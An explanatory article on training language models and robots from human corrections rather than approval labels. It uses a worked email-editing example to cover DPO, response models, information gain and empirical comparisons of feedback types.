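# Training models on human corrections instead of approval labels

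## What a correction is and how a model can learn from it

Methods for learning from corrections train a machine-learning model on the changes people make to its proposals. A proposal may be a draft text, a guess at the person's next action or a planned movement of a robot arm. The person does something different, and the training step uses the difference. These methods are usually compared with training on approval labels, which are binary judgements such as a thumbs up or a thumbs down.

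Suppose Tom asks an email assistant built on a language model to write to his colleague Priya Raman about moving Thursday's budget meeting to Friday. The assistant drafts: "Dear Ms Raman, I hope you are well. Could we possibly move Thursday's budget meeting to Friday? Kind regards, Tom." Tom changes the greeting to "Hi Priya", deletes "I hope you are well" and "possibly", and sends the rest unchanged.

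### From the draft to the update

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2025) studies almost exactly this situation, and its notation is convenient here. The input $x$ holds Tom's instruction and whatever else the assistant can see, such as the earlier thread or his calendar. The proposal is $y$, and the text Tom sends is $y'$. The correction is $y'$ together with the $y$ it replaces. If Tom had sent the draft unchanged, $y'$ would equal $y$, and the log would hold an empty edit.

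A program can compute an edit cost from the two texts, which measures how much the person changed the text. Tom replaced two words and deleted seven, so a plain word count gives 9. Misra and colleagues divide by the length of the proposal, here 20 words, which would give 0.45.

A single correction may contain several changes made for different reasons. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026), which studies doctors' edits to machine-drafted notes, defines an "atomic edit" as the smallest change in the text that a single intention of the writer explains. By that definition Tom made two atomic edits, one to make the greeting friendlier and one to shorten the message, which took deletions in two places. The log records only the words, so splitting the correction this way involves some guessing about his intentions.

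The last step is to update the model, and many systems skip it. Sporring (2026), in *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations*, distinguishes fixing the current output from training a model to do better next time. He writes about image segmentation, which means marking which pixels belong to which object. A click can fix the outline on the screen without changing the model. Some systems he reviews fall between the two. One adjusts its parameters for a single image only, and another leaves its parameters unchanged but keeps finished examples to consult later. Tom's edit fixes his email either way, but it becomes training data only if somebody uses it to change what the assistant drafts next time.

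Researchers came to this loop from several fields. In image labelling, Sporring points to Crayons, a 2003 system whose users painted examples, looked at the resulting classification and painted over its mistakes. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) starts from online ranking. A searcher who gets results A, B, C, D and clicks on B and D has in effect returned a better ordering, though probably not the best one. The paper also gives the example of users who correct machine translations. In robotics, people made corrections by pushing the robot's arm. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) credits Bajcsy and colleagues with treating these pushes as evidence of what the person wants, whereas most earlier work had used them only to change the arm's path. Writing and coding assistants built on language models accumulate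 users' edits through ordinary use.

### What else Tom could have done

Tom had other ways of reacting to the assistant, and each leaves the learner with something different.

| Feedback | What Tom does | What the learner receives |
|---|---|---|
| Approval label | Clicks thumbs down on the draft | One draft and a yes or no |
| Choice between two outputs | Reads two drafts and picks the shorter | Two drafts, both from the model, and the name of the winner |
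| Demonstration | Writes the email himself without seeing a draft | A finished email, with no draft to compare it to |
| Verbal criticism | Types "too stiff, and too long" | A remark about the draft, which software must still turn into a change |
| Correction | Edits the draft and sends it | The draft, the sent email and every difference between them |

Tom also has a different motive. Companies usually pay annotators to choose between pairs of outputs, whereas Tom edits because he needs the email. Misra and colleagues infer that edits should be of reasonable quality. That seems fair, although if Tom is in a hurry, he also has a reason to stop editing early.

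In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) treat each of these reactions as a choice from a set of options, and assume that the person picks better options with higher probability. When Tom compares two drafts, the set is those two drafts, and everyone can see them. When he writes from scratch, the set is every email he could have written. When he criticizes a draft, the set is everything he could have said, and the learner needs a further rule that links each remark to the outputs it would permit. Jeon and colleagues also cite studies in which people reward and punish according to their expectations, so a thumbs down compares the draft with the email Tom expected, which nobody else can see.

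A correction fits the scheme in two ways. A method can treat Tom's edit as a choice between two texts, the draft and his own, or as a choice among all the edits he could have made. The second reading gives more information from the same correction, because the words he left alone also count as evidence. It is also easier to get wrong, because nobody observes which edits Tom considered, and Jeon and colleagues warn that assuming the wrong set can lead to worse conclusions about what the person values. Any such assumption about how preferences, effort and mistakes produce the observed edit is called a human response model, and every method of learning from corrections contains one, if only by default.

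Verbal criticism lets a person state the rule directly, but stating it well is hard. *TellOnce* (2026), which studies spoken-style corrections of coding agents, uses a simulated user to supply the criticism and checks the simulator against the judgements of five real researchers. The simulator was good at deciding when a correction was due, with a precision of 0.864 and a recall of 0.953. But in the cases that called for a correction, its remarks recovered the preference that human labellers had identified only about two thirds of the time. This result comes from a simulator, not people, but it suggests that noticing a fault and naming the rule behind it are separate skills.

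### How the difference becomes training

One logged correction contains three kinds of training data: a text to imitate, a pair of texts in which one is better, and a quantity to minimize. Researchers have mostly studied these separately, but the methods for using them rely on the same few mathematical ideas.

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole email. Since that number is minute, practitioners work with its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

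$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. If the model gives "Dear" a probability of 0.6 as the opening word and "Hi" a probability of 0.1, the log-probabilities are −0.51 and −2.30. Log-probabilities closer to zero mean more likely text.

Supervised fine-tuning raises the log-probability of a target text. With corrections, the target is the version the person sent, and training looks for the model that maximises

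$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \pi(y'_i \mid x_i)$$

over $n$ logged cases. The draft $y$ does not appear in the formula. Training therefore pushes up "Hi Priya", and it also pushes up "Kind regards", which the model wrote and Tom merely left in place. It would push up things the model had no means of knowing, too. Had Tom added that the large meeting room is free on Friday, because someone told him so in the corridor, imitation would teach the assistant to announce free rooms. This is a common problem in at least one field. In a collection of 30,000 clinical encounters, Jeong and colleagues estimate that more than 45% of the notes that clinicians edited contain at least one change that the model's input does not support.

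Reinforcement learning does without a target text and needs only a score. The model writes a draft, the draft earns a reward or incurs a cost, and the update makes the better-scoring drafts more probable. With the edit cost $c$ as the score, the aim is to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,c(x, y)\,]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the drafts that the model would write. The trouble is that the log holds costs only for drafts that Tom saw. For a new draft, either Tom has to edit it or a second model has to estimate how much he would change. Misra and colleagues describe how to fit such a cost model to the logged drafts and their costs.

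Training against an estimate tends to drive the model towards drafts unlike any in the log, where the estimate is worth little. The standard remedy is a charge for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is the model as it stood before this training step:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,c(x, y)\,] + \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. To compute it, one samples drafts from the new model, subtracts the reference model's log-probability for each draft from the new model's, and averages the differences. The factor $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty keeps the model in the region where the learned score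 is accurate and preserves variety in its answers, since training might otherwise settle on a single high-scoring one.

Preferences need one more ingredient, a theory of how people choose. The most popular is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every text has a hidden score $r$ and that the chance of preferring one text to another depends on the difference between their scores:

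$$P(y' \succ y \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y') - r(x, y)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

When two texts have equal scores, the formula gives each a 0.5 probability of being chosen, and when one leads by 2, its probability is 0.88. The formula therefore allows for mistaken choices and makes them more likely when the scores are close. In conventional reinforcement learning from human feedback, engineers first use this formula to fit a reward model to people's choices, then run reinforcement learning on that reward with the KL penalty.

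Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the penalised problem has an exact solution. The best model is the reference model with each text's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Turned around, this expresses the score of a text as $\beta \log (\pi / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the input. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two scores for the same input, so that term cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing but log-probabilities:

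$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

In the preference pair from Tom's correction, the sent email is the better text and the draft is the worse one. Before training, both ratios equal 1 and their logarithms are zero, so the formula gives a probability of 0.5 that Tom prefers his own version. If $\beta$ is 1 and training doubles the probability of the sent email and halves that of the draft, the figure rises to 0.8. Each update gives more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting can cause the model to degenerate.

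### When the model predicts the person

In Tom's case, the correction is the difference between what the model produced and what he was willing to send. A model can also be corrected when it offers him nothing and only predicts what he will do. Suppose Priya answers and the model predicts that Tom will reply at once, but he archives her message and opens his calendar. No one has edited anything, but the prediction serves as the proposal and Tom's action as the response, and the model can train on the difference between them.

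*Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026) describes LongNAP, a predictor of this kind built from a month of phone use by 20 people. It uses 16 recent actions to predict the next 8. A second language model compares the prediction with what the person did and scores their similarity from 0 to 1, and this score is the reward for reinforcement learning. Models for individual users averaged 0.38 on later weeks of the same person's data, compared with 0.21 for supervised fine-tuning of the same base model. The researchers set a similarity of 0.5 as the threshold for a mostly correct prediction. LongNAP met it 17.1% of the time, and about 26% of the time on its most confident predictions. The recordings come from March and April 2021, so the participants never saw the predictions and could not object to them.

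A wrong prediction of someone's behaviour is a reason to revise one's estimate of that person's state of mind. *The social brain?*, an article on how people read one another's minds, compares this to lifting a coffee pot. If the hand rises faster than expected, the error shows that the pot is lighter than one had assumed.

A predictor may learn what a person will do without learning what the person wants. Shaikh and colleagues give the example of a user who snoozes an alarm at 7:00, 7:01 and 7:02. A good predictor forecasts another snooze, but the user presumably set the alarm in order to get up. An assistant that silenced it would be acting on an accurate forecast but against the user's purpose.

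Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, illustrate the point with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest would like more, while the guest is hoping that someone will take the bowl away. In their mathematical model of an online platform, an impulsive part of the user sometimes decides before a reflective part can, and time spent on the platform can rise while the user's benefit falls. People's choices can also differ from what they want because they hold false beliefs. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) accounts for both temptation and false beliefs when inferring preferences from choices, so the same behaviour sometimes has more than one explanation. Tom may have put off his reply because he dislikes writing to Priya or because he thinks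 she is on holiday, and a longer record of the same delay would not show which reason is right.

Edits are also behaviour, so they too can mislead a model about what someone wants, though less than a phone log can. Tom may have kept "Kind regards" because he likes it or because he never read that far. But he had the proposed email in front of him and put his name to the edited version, whereas a phone log records no such decision. A model trained on Tom's edits can reasonably draft his next email, but one trained to predict his habits still needs separate evidence of which habits he would like help with.

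## What a correction tells a model that approval does not

When Tom deletes "I hope you are well" from an email, the log records what he did to that email. To write the next one better, the assistant needs to know what he likes. The deletion is evidence of what he likes only under a human response model, which is an assumption about how people's preferences affect what they do. If everybody deleted that sentence, whatever their taste in emails, Tom's deletion would reveal nothing about his taste.

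### From the edit to the preference

In the "reward-rational implicit choice" of Jeon and colleagues, the probability that a person picks response $e$ from the set $E$ of available responses grows exponentially with its value:

$$P(e \mid \theta, E) = \frac{\exp(\beta \, v_\theta(e))}{\sum_{e' \in E} \exp(\beta \, v_\theta(e'))}$$

Here $\theta$ is the person's preference, and $v_\theta(e)$ is how much someone with that preference values what the response leads to. The factor $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. (It is unrelated to the $\beta$ that weights the KL penalty.) At $\beta = 0$ the person picks at random, and when $\beta$ is large they almost always pick the best option. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula from the idea that people settle for options that are good enough. If we know only how far a person's choices fall short of the best on average,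 the formula gives the distribution that adds no further assumptions, and each average shortfall corresponds to one value of $\beta$.

The learner assigns values to outcomes, so it also needs a rule that links each human response, such as a click or a push, to an outcome. Jeon and colleagues call this rule a grounding function. For an edited email, the rule is trivial because the edited text is the outcome. For a push on a robot's arm, the rule has to specify how the rest of the movement would change, so they bend the path smoothly to pass through the new point. A thumbs down produces no text, so they link it to the email that the person expected.

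With an approval label, the set $E$ has two members, approve and reject. With a correction, $E$ contains every edit the person could have made, plus the option of leaving the draft alone. The denominator sums over all of $E$, so the edit the person chose counts as evidence against every edit they didn't choose.

Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that crosses a room with a rug. The unknown reward has three parts, for avoiding the rug, keeping it clean and reaching the goal. If a person prefers a route around the rug to one across it, the learner can discard every reward on which crossing the rug is good. If the person instead corrects the route by moving it off the rug, the learner can also discard rewards on which a dirty rug is good, because some of the other possible corrections would have grazed the rug. It learns nothing about the goal, because every available correction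 ends at the goal.

### A worked example

Suppose Priya starts using the same assistant, which has no record of her edits. It considers three preferences equally likely: she wants shorter drafts, more formal drafts or drafts with more facts. It also has a response model, which gives these probabilities for what she does with a draft:

| If Priya wants | Leaves it alone | Makes it shorter | Makes it more formal | Adds facts |
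|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter drafts | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| More formal drafts | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| More facts | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.64 |

With $\beta = 1$, the formula above gives these numbers if the draft is worth 0.92 to her, the version she wants is worth 2.08, and the other two versions are worth 0.

If Priya gives only approval labels, and rejects exactly those drafts that she would otherwise have edited, a rejection has a probability of 0.8 under each of the three preferences. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each preference by the probability of the observed response under that preference, then rescales the results to add up to one. Multiplying each prior of one third by 0.8 and rescaling gives one third again, so the assistant can infer that the draft failed but not why.

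If she shortens the draft instead, the products are $\tfrac13 \times 0.64 = 0.213$ for "shorter" and $\tfrac13 \times 0.08 = 0.027$ for each of the others. Rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.8 for "shorter" and 0.1 for each of the others.

Entropy measures the uncertainty before and after in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss:

$$H = -\sum_\theta P(\theta) \log_2 P(\theta)$$

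Three equally likely preferences have an entropy of 1.58 bits. The correction reduces this to 0.92 bits, a gain of about 0.66 bits, while the rejection gained 0. Either of the other two corrections would provide as much information as this one. A draft left alone provides none in this example, because Priya leaves drafts alone equally often under every preference. Since she corrects 80% of drafts, the expected gain is $0.8 \times 0.66$, or about 0.53 bits.

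Much of this depends on which alternatives the learner considers. Suppose the learner treats the same correction as a choice between two texts, the draft and the shortened version. By the formula, Priya would prefer the shortened version with probability 0.76 if she wants shorter drafts and 0.29 otherwise. The probabilities then move only to 0.57, 0.21 and 0.21, a gain of 0.17 bits. This comparison leaves out the fact that she could have made the email more formal but didn't.

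The assumed $\beta$ also matters. A learner that set it to 2 would put the probability of "shorter" at 0.97 after one correction, when Priya's actual behaviour justifies only 0.8. A second shortened draft would justify 0.97. If her second correction instead makes a draft more formal, the probabilities go from 0.8 for "shorter" to 0.47 each for "shorter" and "more formal" and 0.06 for the third preference, and the uncertainty rises from 0.92 to 1.26 bits. Sporring points out that the gain from a single response can be negative when an unexpected response spreads the probabilities out again. The added uncertainty is appropriate here, since one of her two corrections was probably a stray.

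The value for rejection is zero only because this draft was equally unsatisfactory under all three preferences. Had the assistant sent a very formal draft, Priya might have approved it with a probability of 0.8 if she likes formality and 0.2 if she does not. A rejection would then lower the probability of "more formal" from 0.33 to 0.11, and the label would provide 0.25 bits on average. Approval labels can therefore reveal preferences when the drafts vary in ways that relate to those preferences. But a label with two possible values can provide at most one bit on average, and getting near that limit takes some planning.

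### The approval inside the correction

Anyone who has a log of corrections can turn it into a log of approvals by writing "approved" beside each unchanged draft and "rejected" beside each changed one. The reverse is impossible. If $R$ is the full response and $A$ records only whether the draft changed, the information about the preference splits into two parts:

$$I(\theta; R) = I(\theta; A) + I(\theta; R \mid A)$$

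The term on the left is the expected gain from seeing the correction. The right side is the expected gain from learning only whether the draft changed, plus the further gain from then learning how it changed. Neither term on the right can be negative, so the correction is worth at least as much as the approval. In Priya's case the split is $0.53 = 0 + 0.53$, so all of the gain comes from learning how the draft changed.

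The proof assumes that people behave the same under both schemes. Priya has to approve exactly the drafts she would have sent unchanged. Otherwise, the approvals reconstructed from her edits differ from the ones she would have given if asked, and the inequality covers only the reconstructed ones.

### What an unchanged draft means

An obvious reason to doubt the condition is that editing takes effort. Jeon and colleagues mention that their formula can account for this if the person weighs the value of the result against the work of producing it. Suppose the effort of making any edit subtracts 1.39 from its value to Priya, on the scale used above. She then leaves half of all drafts alone, makes the matching correction with a probability of 0.4 and makes each of the others with a probability of 0.05. A shortened draft still moves the probabilities to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, but she shortens fewer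 drafts, so the expected gain falls from 0.53 to 0.33 bits.

The larger loss comes from the drafts that Priya leaves alone. According to Sporring, a fault appears in a log of corrections only if the person is shown it, pays attention to it, recognises it as an error and marks it. Suppose Priya opens 90% of faulty email drafts, reads the relevant sentence in 70% of those, notices the fault in 80% of those and thinks it worth fixing in 60% of those. She would correct about 30% of the faulty drafts and send the other 70% as they are.

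If half of all drafts have a fault and Priya never edits a clean one, an empty edit lowers the probability of a fault only from 0.5 to 0.41. A thumbs up from someone who has read the draft and judges 85% of drafts correctly lowers it to 0.15. On average, the edits give 0.17 bits of information about whether a draft has a fault, and the explicit labels give 0.39. Approval is more informative here, which doesn't contradict the proof, because asking Priya for a judgement changed what she did. The labels lose this advantage if she clicks the thumbs up out of habit.

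These rates are invented, and Sporring's point is an argument, not a measurement. The size of the problem will differ between a doctor who signs a medical note and someone who accepts a code completion. Sporring compares the situation to learning from positive and unlabelled examples, where a marked case is informative and an unmarked one could be either kind. On this view, unchanged text is unlabelled, and a training method that counts every unchanged sentence as approved makes an additional assumption. The log still needs to include empty edits, because without them nobody can tell how often a person saw a draft and did nothing.

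Some interfaces offer both a thumbs down and an edit box, and a person's choice between them is itself evidence. Jeon and colleagues tested this in a simulation where a robot heads for a goal near some lava, and a simulated person can either correct its path or switch it off. In one layout, every possible correction led through the lava, so the person switched the robot off. A learner that took account of the unused option became more confident that lava was bad than one that interpreted the switch-off alone, and it chose better routes on new maps. This advantage depended on the person choosing sensibly between the two kinds of feedback. When the person chose at random, a learner that assumed a sensible choice did markedly worse. If Priya clicks thumbs down and leaves the text alone, she may think the draft is beyond repair, or she may not have time to edit it.

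A response model can also fail because the true reason for a correction is missing from its list of preferences. Priya might shorten a draft because one sentence in it was false. The assistant in the example doesn't have that reason on its list, so it would conclude that she likes short emails. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) describes a remedy from robotics, proposed by Bobu and colleagues, that weights each correction by how well the robot's current hypotheses can explain it. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald add that the timing of a correction can also be evidence.

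### Bits about wording

An edit to an email contains a good deal more than half a bit of information, but most of it has nothing to do with the three preferences. The uncertainty about a response, before one sees it, splits as follows:

$$H(R) = I(\theta; R) + H(R \mid \theta)$$

The last term is the uncertainty that would remain if we knew the preference. For Priya, $H(R)$ is 1.99 bits, of which 0.53 concern her preference and 1.46 come from the variability of her behaviour. Suppose she can make each correction in 16 equally likely ways, such as by cutting different phrases, and her preference doesn't affect which one she picks. $H(R)$ then rises to 5.19 bits, but the part about her preference is still 0.53.

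Sporring draws the same distinction for image labels. If every candidate model gives a pixel a 50% chance of belonging to an object, learning the true label removes one bit of uncertainty about the pixel but none about which model is right.

Whether the model should learn Priya's wording depends on its purpose. If it is supposed to write in her voice, the list of preferences should include her habit of signing off with "Best". If it is supposed to find out how much detail she wants, the sign-off is irrelevant. Sporring warns against confusing these purposes, because a model can get better at predicting a person's corrections without getting better at the task. For example, it may predict Priya's edits better only because it has learned which synonyms she likes.

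Even information about the right thing improves a model only if the training makes use of it. Sporring gives an exact relation for the case where log loss, the negative log-probability of the correct answer, measures the error:

$$\text{expected improvement} = I(Y; R \mid X) + a_{\text{before}} - a_{\text{after}}$$

$X$ is a case drawn for evaluation, and $Y$ is its correct answer. The first term is the information the response gives about such answers. $a$ is the actual model's extra loss over an ideal Bayesian learner with the same records. If an update fits the correction but makes other predictions worse, $a$ rises, and the model can end up worse even after a perfectly informative correction.

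The first term also depends on what the evaluation covers. In a four-pixel example from Sporring, the labels of two pixels each provide one bit about the target. One pixel carries half the weight in the evaluation and the other an eighth, so learning the first label reduces the error by 0.5 bits and learning the second reduces it by 0.125 bits. A correction to a phrase that Priya uses once a year is like the second label, because the phrase has little weight in the evaluation.

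The same corrections can also give different results in practice, depending on how a system uses them. Sporring cites a 2018 study of BIFSeg, a system for outlining tumours in medical scans, in which two clinical users supplied corrections as scribbles. Starting from the same outlines and scribbles, BIFSeg reached an overlap score of 87.49% for the tumour core, while an older method reached 85.93%. Both methods used the scribbles to correct the scan at hand, not to learn for later patients.

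### Comparing feedback types in experiments

A learner that can measure how much information a response carries can also choose which type of feedback to request. Jeon and colleagues propose computing the expected information gain for each available type and requesting the one with the largest gain, after subtracting a penalty for the person's time if necessary.

In Priya's case this rule does not always favour corrections. Suppose the assistant could instead show her a short version and a formal version and ask which she prefers. At the start, her answer would provide 0.33 bits, compared with 0.53 for a correction. But after she has shortened one draft and made another more formal, "shorter" and "more formal" are equally likely, at 0.47 each. Because the comparison distinguishes between those two, it would now provide 0.47 bits, compared with 0.42 for another correction. It would also take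 her one click.

Jeon and colleagues found a similar pattern with demonstrations instead of corrections. They built eight 25-by-25 grid worlds in which the reward depended on the colours of the cells. They used four for asking questions and four for testing. A simulated person who never made mistakes answered ten questions in each run, and the researchers averaged the results over 50 different true rewards. The first demonstrations ruled out many possible rewards, but later ones added little. Comparisons worked more slowly but eventually identified the reward more precisely. A learner that could request either type did better than one with demonstrations alone and needed fewer questions than one with comparisons alone.

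*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) assumes the same exponential model of choice and proves that collecting demonstrations first, then using them to choose comparison questions, yields at least as much information as the reverse order. The demonstrations give a rough idea of the whole reward, and the comparisons settle particular details. Neither this proof nor the grid worlds involved corrections. A correction resembles a demonstration in that the person chooses from a large set, so the same pattern might hold, but that is an extrapolation.

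Jeon and colleagues include a correction in a case study of a robot arm that has to balance efficiency against its distance from a person and from a table. A designer first wrote a reward that worked in two training environments, but many other rewards fitted those environments equally well and produced bad movements in new ones. A person then corrected one of the robot's paths, which eliminated rewards that sacrificed too much efficiency to stay close to the table. A simple label, a single comparison between two paths, removed the bad rewards that remained. The researchers constructed this example to illustrate the method and did not test how often a label can supplement a correction in this way.

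The broadest comparison here comes from Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, who simulated six types of feedback in ten environments. Six were locomotion tasks for simulated bodies, one was a manipulation task for a robot arm and three were driving tasks. For each type, they generated 10,000 pieces of feedback, trained a reward model on them and then used reinforcement learning to train an agent on that reward. They repeated this with five separate datasets. The types were:

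- ratings from 1 to 10 for a segment of up to 50 steps
- comparisons between two segments
- demonstrations by previously trained expert agents
- corrections
- descriptions, which gave an average reward to a cluster of similar situations
- comparisons between two such clusters

To produce a correction, the researchers reset the simulation to the start of a segment and let the experts try again. If the best attempt scored higher than the original, they kept it and trained the reward model to prefer it. For demonstrations, they paired the same expert segments with random behaviour instead of the original attempts.

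The two types of descriptive feedback, rather than corrections, generally produced the best agents, although demonstrations did best in the swimmer locomotion task. Comparisons still worked relatively well when the researchers reduced the amount of feedback. In the locomotion tasks, the rewards learned from corrections and demonstrations matched the true reward less closely than those learned from other types of feedback. Metz and colleagues attribute this to the experts, whose behaviour is only as good as their training, whereas the simulated ratings and comparisons came directly from the true reward.

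Corrections did worse in an earlier trial by the same researchers, ranking last of five feedback types. The trial used a single task, a running two-legged "cheetah", with feedback on individual steps. When the researchers averaged the reward models from two feedback types, every pair that excluded corrections did better than either of its models alone.

This is a fair warning against assuming that richer feedback leads to better training, but it is weaker evidence about people's edits than it might seem. The study trained the reward model on each correction as a pair, the reading that gave 0.17 bits instead of 0.66 in Priya's case. The experts also replaced the whole segment, while a person who edits a draft usually keeps most of it, which shows which parts needed changing. The study didn't include a plain approval label either. It used ratings from 1 to 10, which can distinguish a poor attempt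 from a hopeless one. And how closely a learned reward matched the true one was a bad guide to the final result. In the humanoid task, agents came near the experts' performance with rewards that matched the true one poorly, particularly those learned from demonstrations.

When Metz and colleagues added errors to the simulated feedback, moderate errors sometimes improved the agents trained on corrections, even though the reward models got worse. They suspect that the errors mostly reversed the ranking of pairs that were similar in quality, so the reward model relied more on pairs with a clear difference. If so, part of the weakness of corrections came from treating a marginal improvement as a firm preference, which a different training method could avoid.

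Simulated feedback also ignores the effort of giving it. The study counts ten thousand corrections and ten thousand comparisons as equal amounts of feedback, but they would not take people equal effort. Sporring reports a 2022 test of the image-labelling program RootPainter that did hold people's time constant. Two of the program's developers labelled three datasets, both by correcting its predictions and by marking images in full. Measurements made with the resulting models explained 80% of the variance in the reference values after corrective labelling and 75% after full labelling. With standard errors of 4 and 7 percentage points, that difference could easily be chance. The order of the methods may also have affected the results, because both developers did the corrective labelling first.

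## Collecting corrections

The developers of Tom's assistant don't pay for his edits, but the edits cover only the emails he happens to need. Developers who want anything else have to ask for it, and what they ask for limits what a model can learn later.

### Users or paid annotators

Users know things about their own tasks that an annotator can only guess. An annotator might well leave "Dear Ms Raman" in Tom's draft, not knowing that he and Priya are on first-name terms. Edits also reveal preferences missing from the prompt, since, as Misra and colleagues point out, people may not list all their preferences there and may not even be aware of them. A developer can train on one user's edits to personalize an assistant, or on many users' edits to learn what most of them like.

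With paid annotators, the developer chooses the inputs, writes the instructions and can give the same draft to several people. This helps with rare or difficult cases, which may hardly appear in a log of everyday use, and with work that needs checking, such as code. But annotators don't have to use the result themselves. They want to finish the task, and in at least one large collection this seems to have made them reluctant to fix serious faults.

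Only Tom's edits can train an assistant to write like Tom, but if the goal is a model that is good at programming in Go, one qualified annotator is probably more useful than a hundred people who don't know Go well.

### Rewriting or marking

The next decision is whether people should rewrite the draft or only mark what is wrong with it. *Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020) was an early test of this choice in machine translation. The participants were ten students, all native German speakers and most of them training as translators. Each student saw 300 English sentences from TED talks with machine translations into German. Each corrected 100 translations, marked the wrong words in another 100, and chose between the two methods for the rest.

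Correcting took about five times as long as marking, or 42 seconds more per sentence. Together these figures imply roughly 10 seconds for marking a sentence and a little over 50 for correcting it. Corrections also took 0.6 clicks and keystrokes per character, compared with 0.03 for marks. (The paper's conclusion puts the saving at "several orders of magnitude", which is more than these figures support.)

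When the students could choose between marking and correcting, they marked 61.9% of the time. Yet 60% of them said afterwards that they generally preferred correcting, even though marking was faster and therefore paid more per hour. One reason may be that a mark cannot show that a word is missing or that the word order is wrong. Several students said they corrected sentences that needed insertions or reordering and marked those that only contained wrong words.

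Students also agreed less on marks than on corrections. Kreutzer and colleagues compared the share of words that each student marked or changed in a sentence. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.54 for corrections and 0.20 for marks. Both kinds of feedback still improved the translation model.

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) reports newer measurements, taken on long answers from language models. Annotators compared two answers to a deliberately difficult question and marked the passages they liked and disliked. A language model then rewrote the disliked passages. The annotators needed 455 seconds per item, 9% more than the 419 seconds they needed when they only picked the better answer. They marked an average of 4.7 disliked passages in each answer,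 and each rewrite made a further preference pair, so one item produced an average of 10.4 pairs instead of one.

That is 44 seconds per pair, which makes the method look faster than it is, because all ten pairs depend on one person's reading and a model wrote the replacements. The timings do suggest that a few marks add little work when people compare two long answers, since picking the better one already requires careful reading. Correcting a single translated sentence is mostly typing, because the sentence takes only seconds to read. This study timed only the marking, so it doesn't show whether people can also *rewrite* passages of a long answer in modest extra time.

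*onPanda* (2026) compares three ways of getting a good answer from an annotator. Annotators can edit a draft until it is good enough to imitate, rank four drafts, or correct individual tokens, which is the paper's own method. Ranking fails when all four drafts are unusable. The researchers report that correcting tokens saves time without lowering quality. When GPT-5.5 compared the resulting answers in pairs, answers from token-level correction won 66.7% of their comparisons. Human judges compared them only with the edited drafts and preferred them 54.8% of the time, which is close to a tie. The timings do not include thumbs up or down ratings, the quickest feedback to give.

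### How much to change

An editor can either fix only what is wrong or make the text as good as possible. If Tom makes minimal changes, every difference between the two versions points to a fault, and the words he keeps are at least tolerable. Minimal changes are also faster, but they may leave a mediocre email, and a model that imitates it will learn to write mediocre emails. Misra and colleagues raise this problem for users, who may improve a draft but still leave it far from the best one. An editor who aims for the best possible text provides a better example to imitate, but is also more likely to replace phrases that were fine. The instruction to editors should therefore depend on whether the developer wants a text to imitate or evidence about particular faults.

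The number of passes involves a similar trade-off. A single pass takes little work but reflects one person's judgement. A second reader will catch some faults the first one missed, but the final text then mixes two people's preferences. If the log keeps the version after each pass, a developer can still tell who changed what and can treat each version as an improvement on the one before. Tom will not sit through a second pass just to help train the assistant, so in practice this option exists only for paid work.

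### What to record

In professional translation, it is common to publish the corrected text and discard the machine's draft. As Berger, Exel and colleagues note in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024), this turns a correction into an ordinary example translation and loses the editor's judgement of what was wrong. So the log has to hold both texts, and it needs some information about how one became the other. For Tom's email, a complete record could look like this:

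| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input | "Write to Priya Raman about moving Thursday's budget meeting to Friday", with the earlier thread and Tom's calendar as they stood at 9:14 |
| Model version | Assistant 2.3, with its standing instructions and settings |
| Proposal | "Dear Ms Raman, I hope you are well. Could we possibly move Thursday's budget meeting to Friday? Kind regards, Tom." |
| Final version | "Hi Priya, Could we move Thursday's budget meeting to Friday? Kind regards, Tom." |
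| Outcome | Edited and sent |
| Time spent | 38 seconds with the draft on screen, 15 of them before the first change |
| Reason for the edit | Tom gave none |

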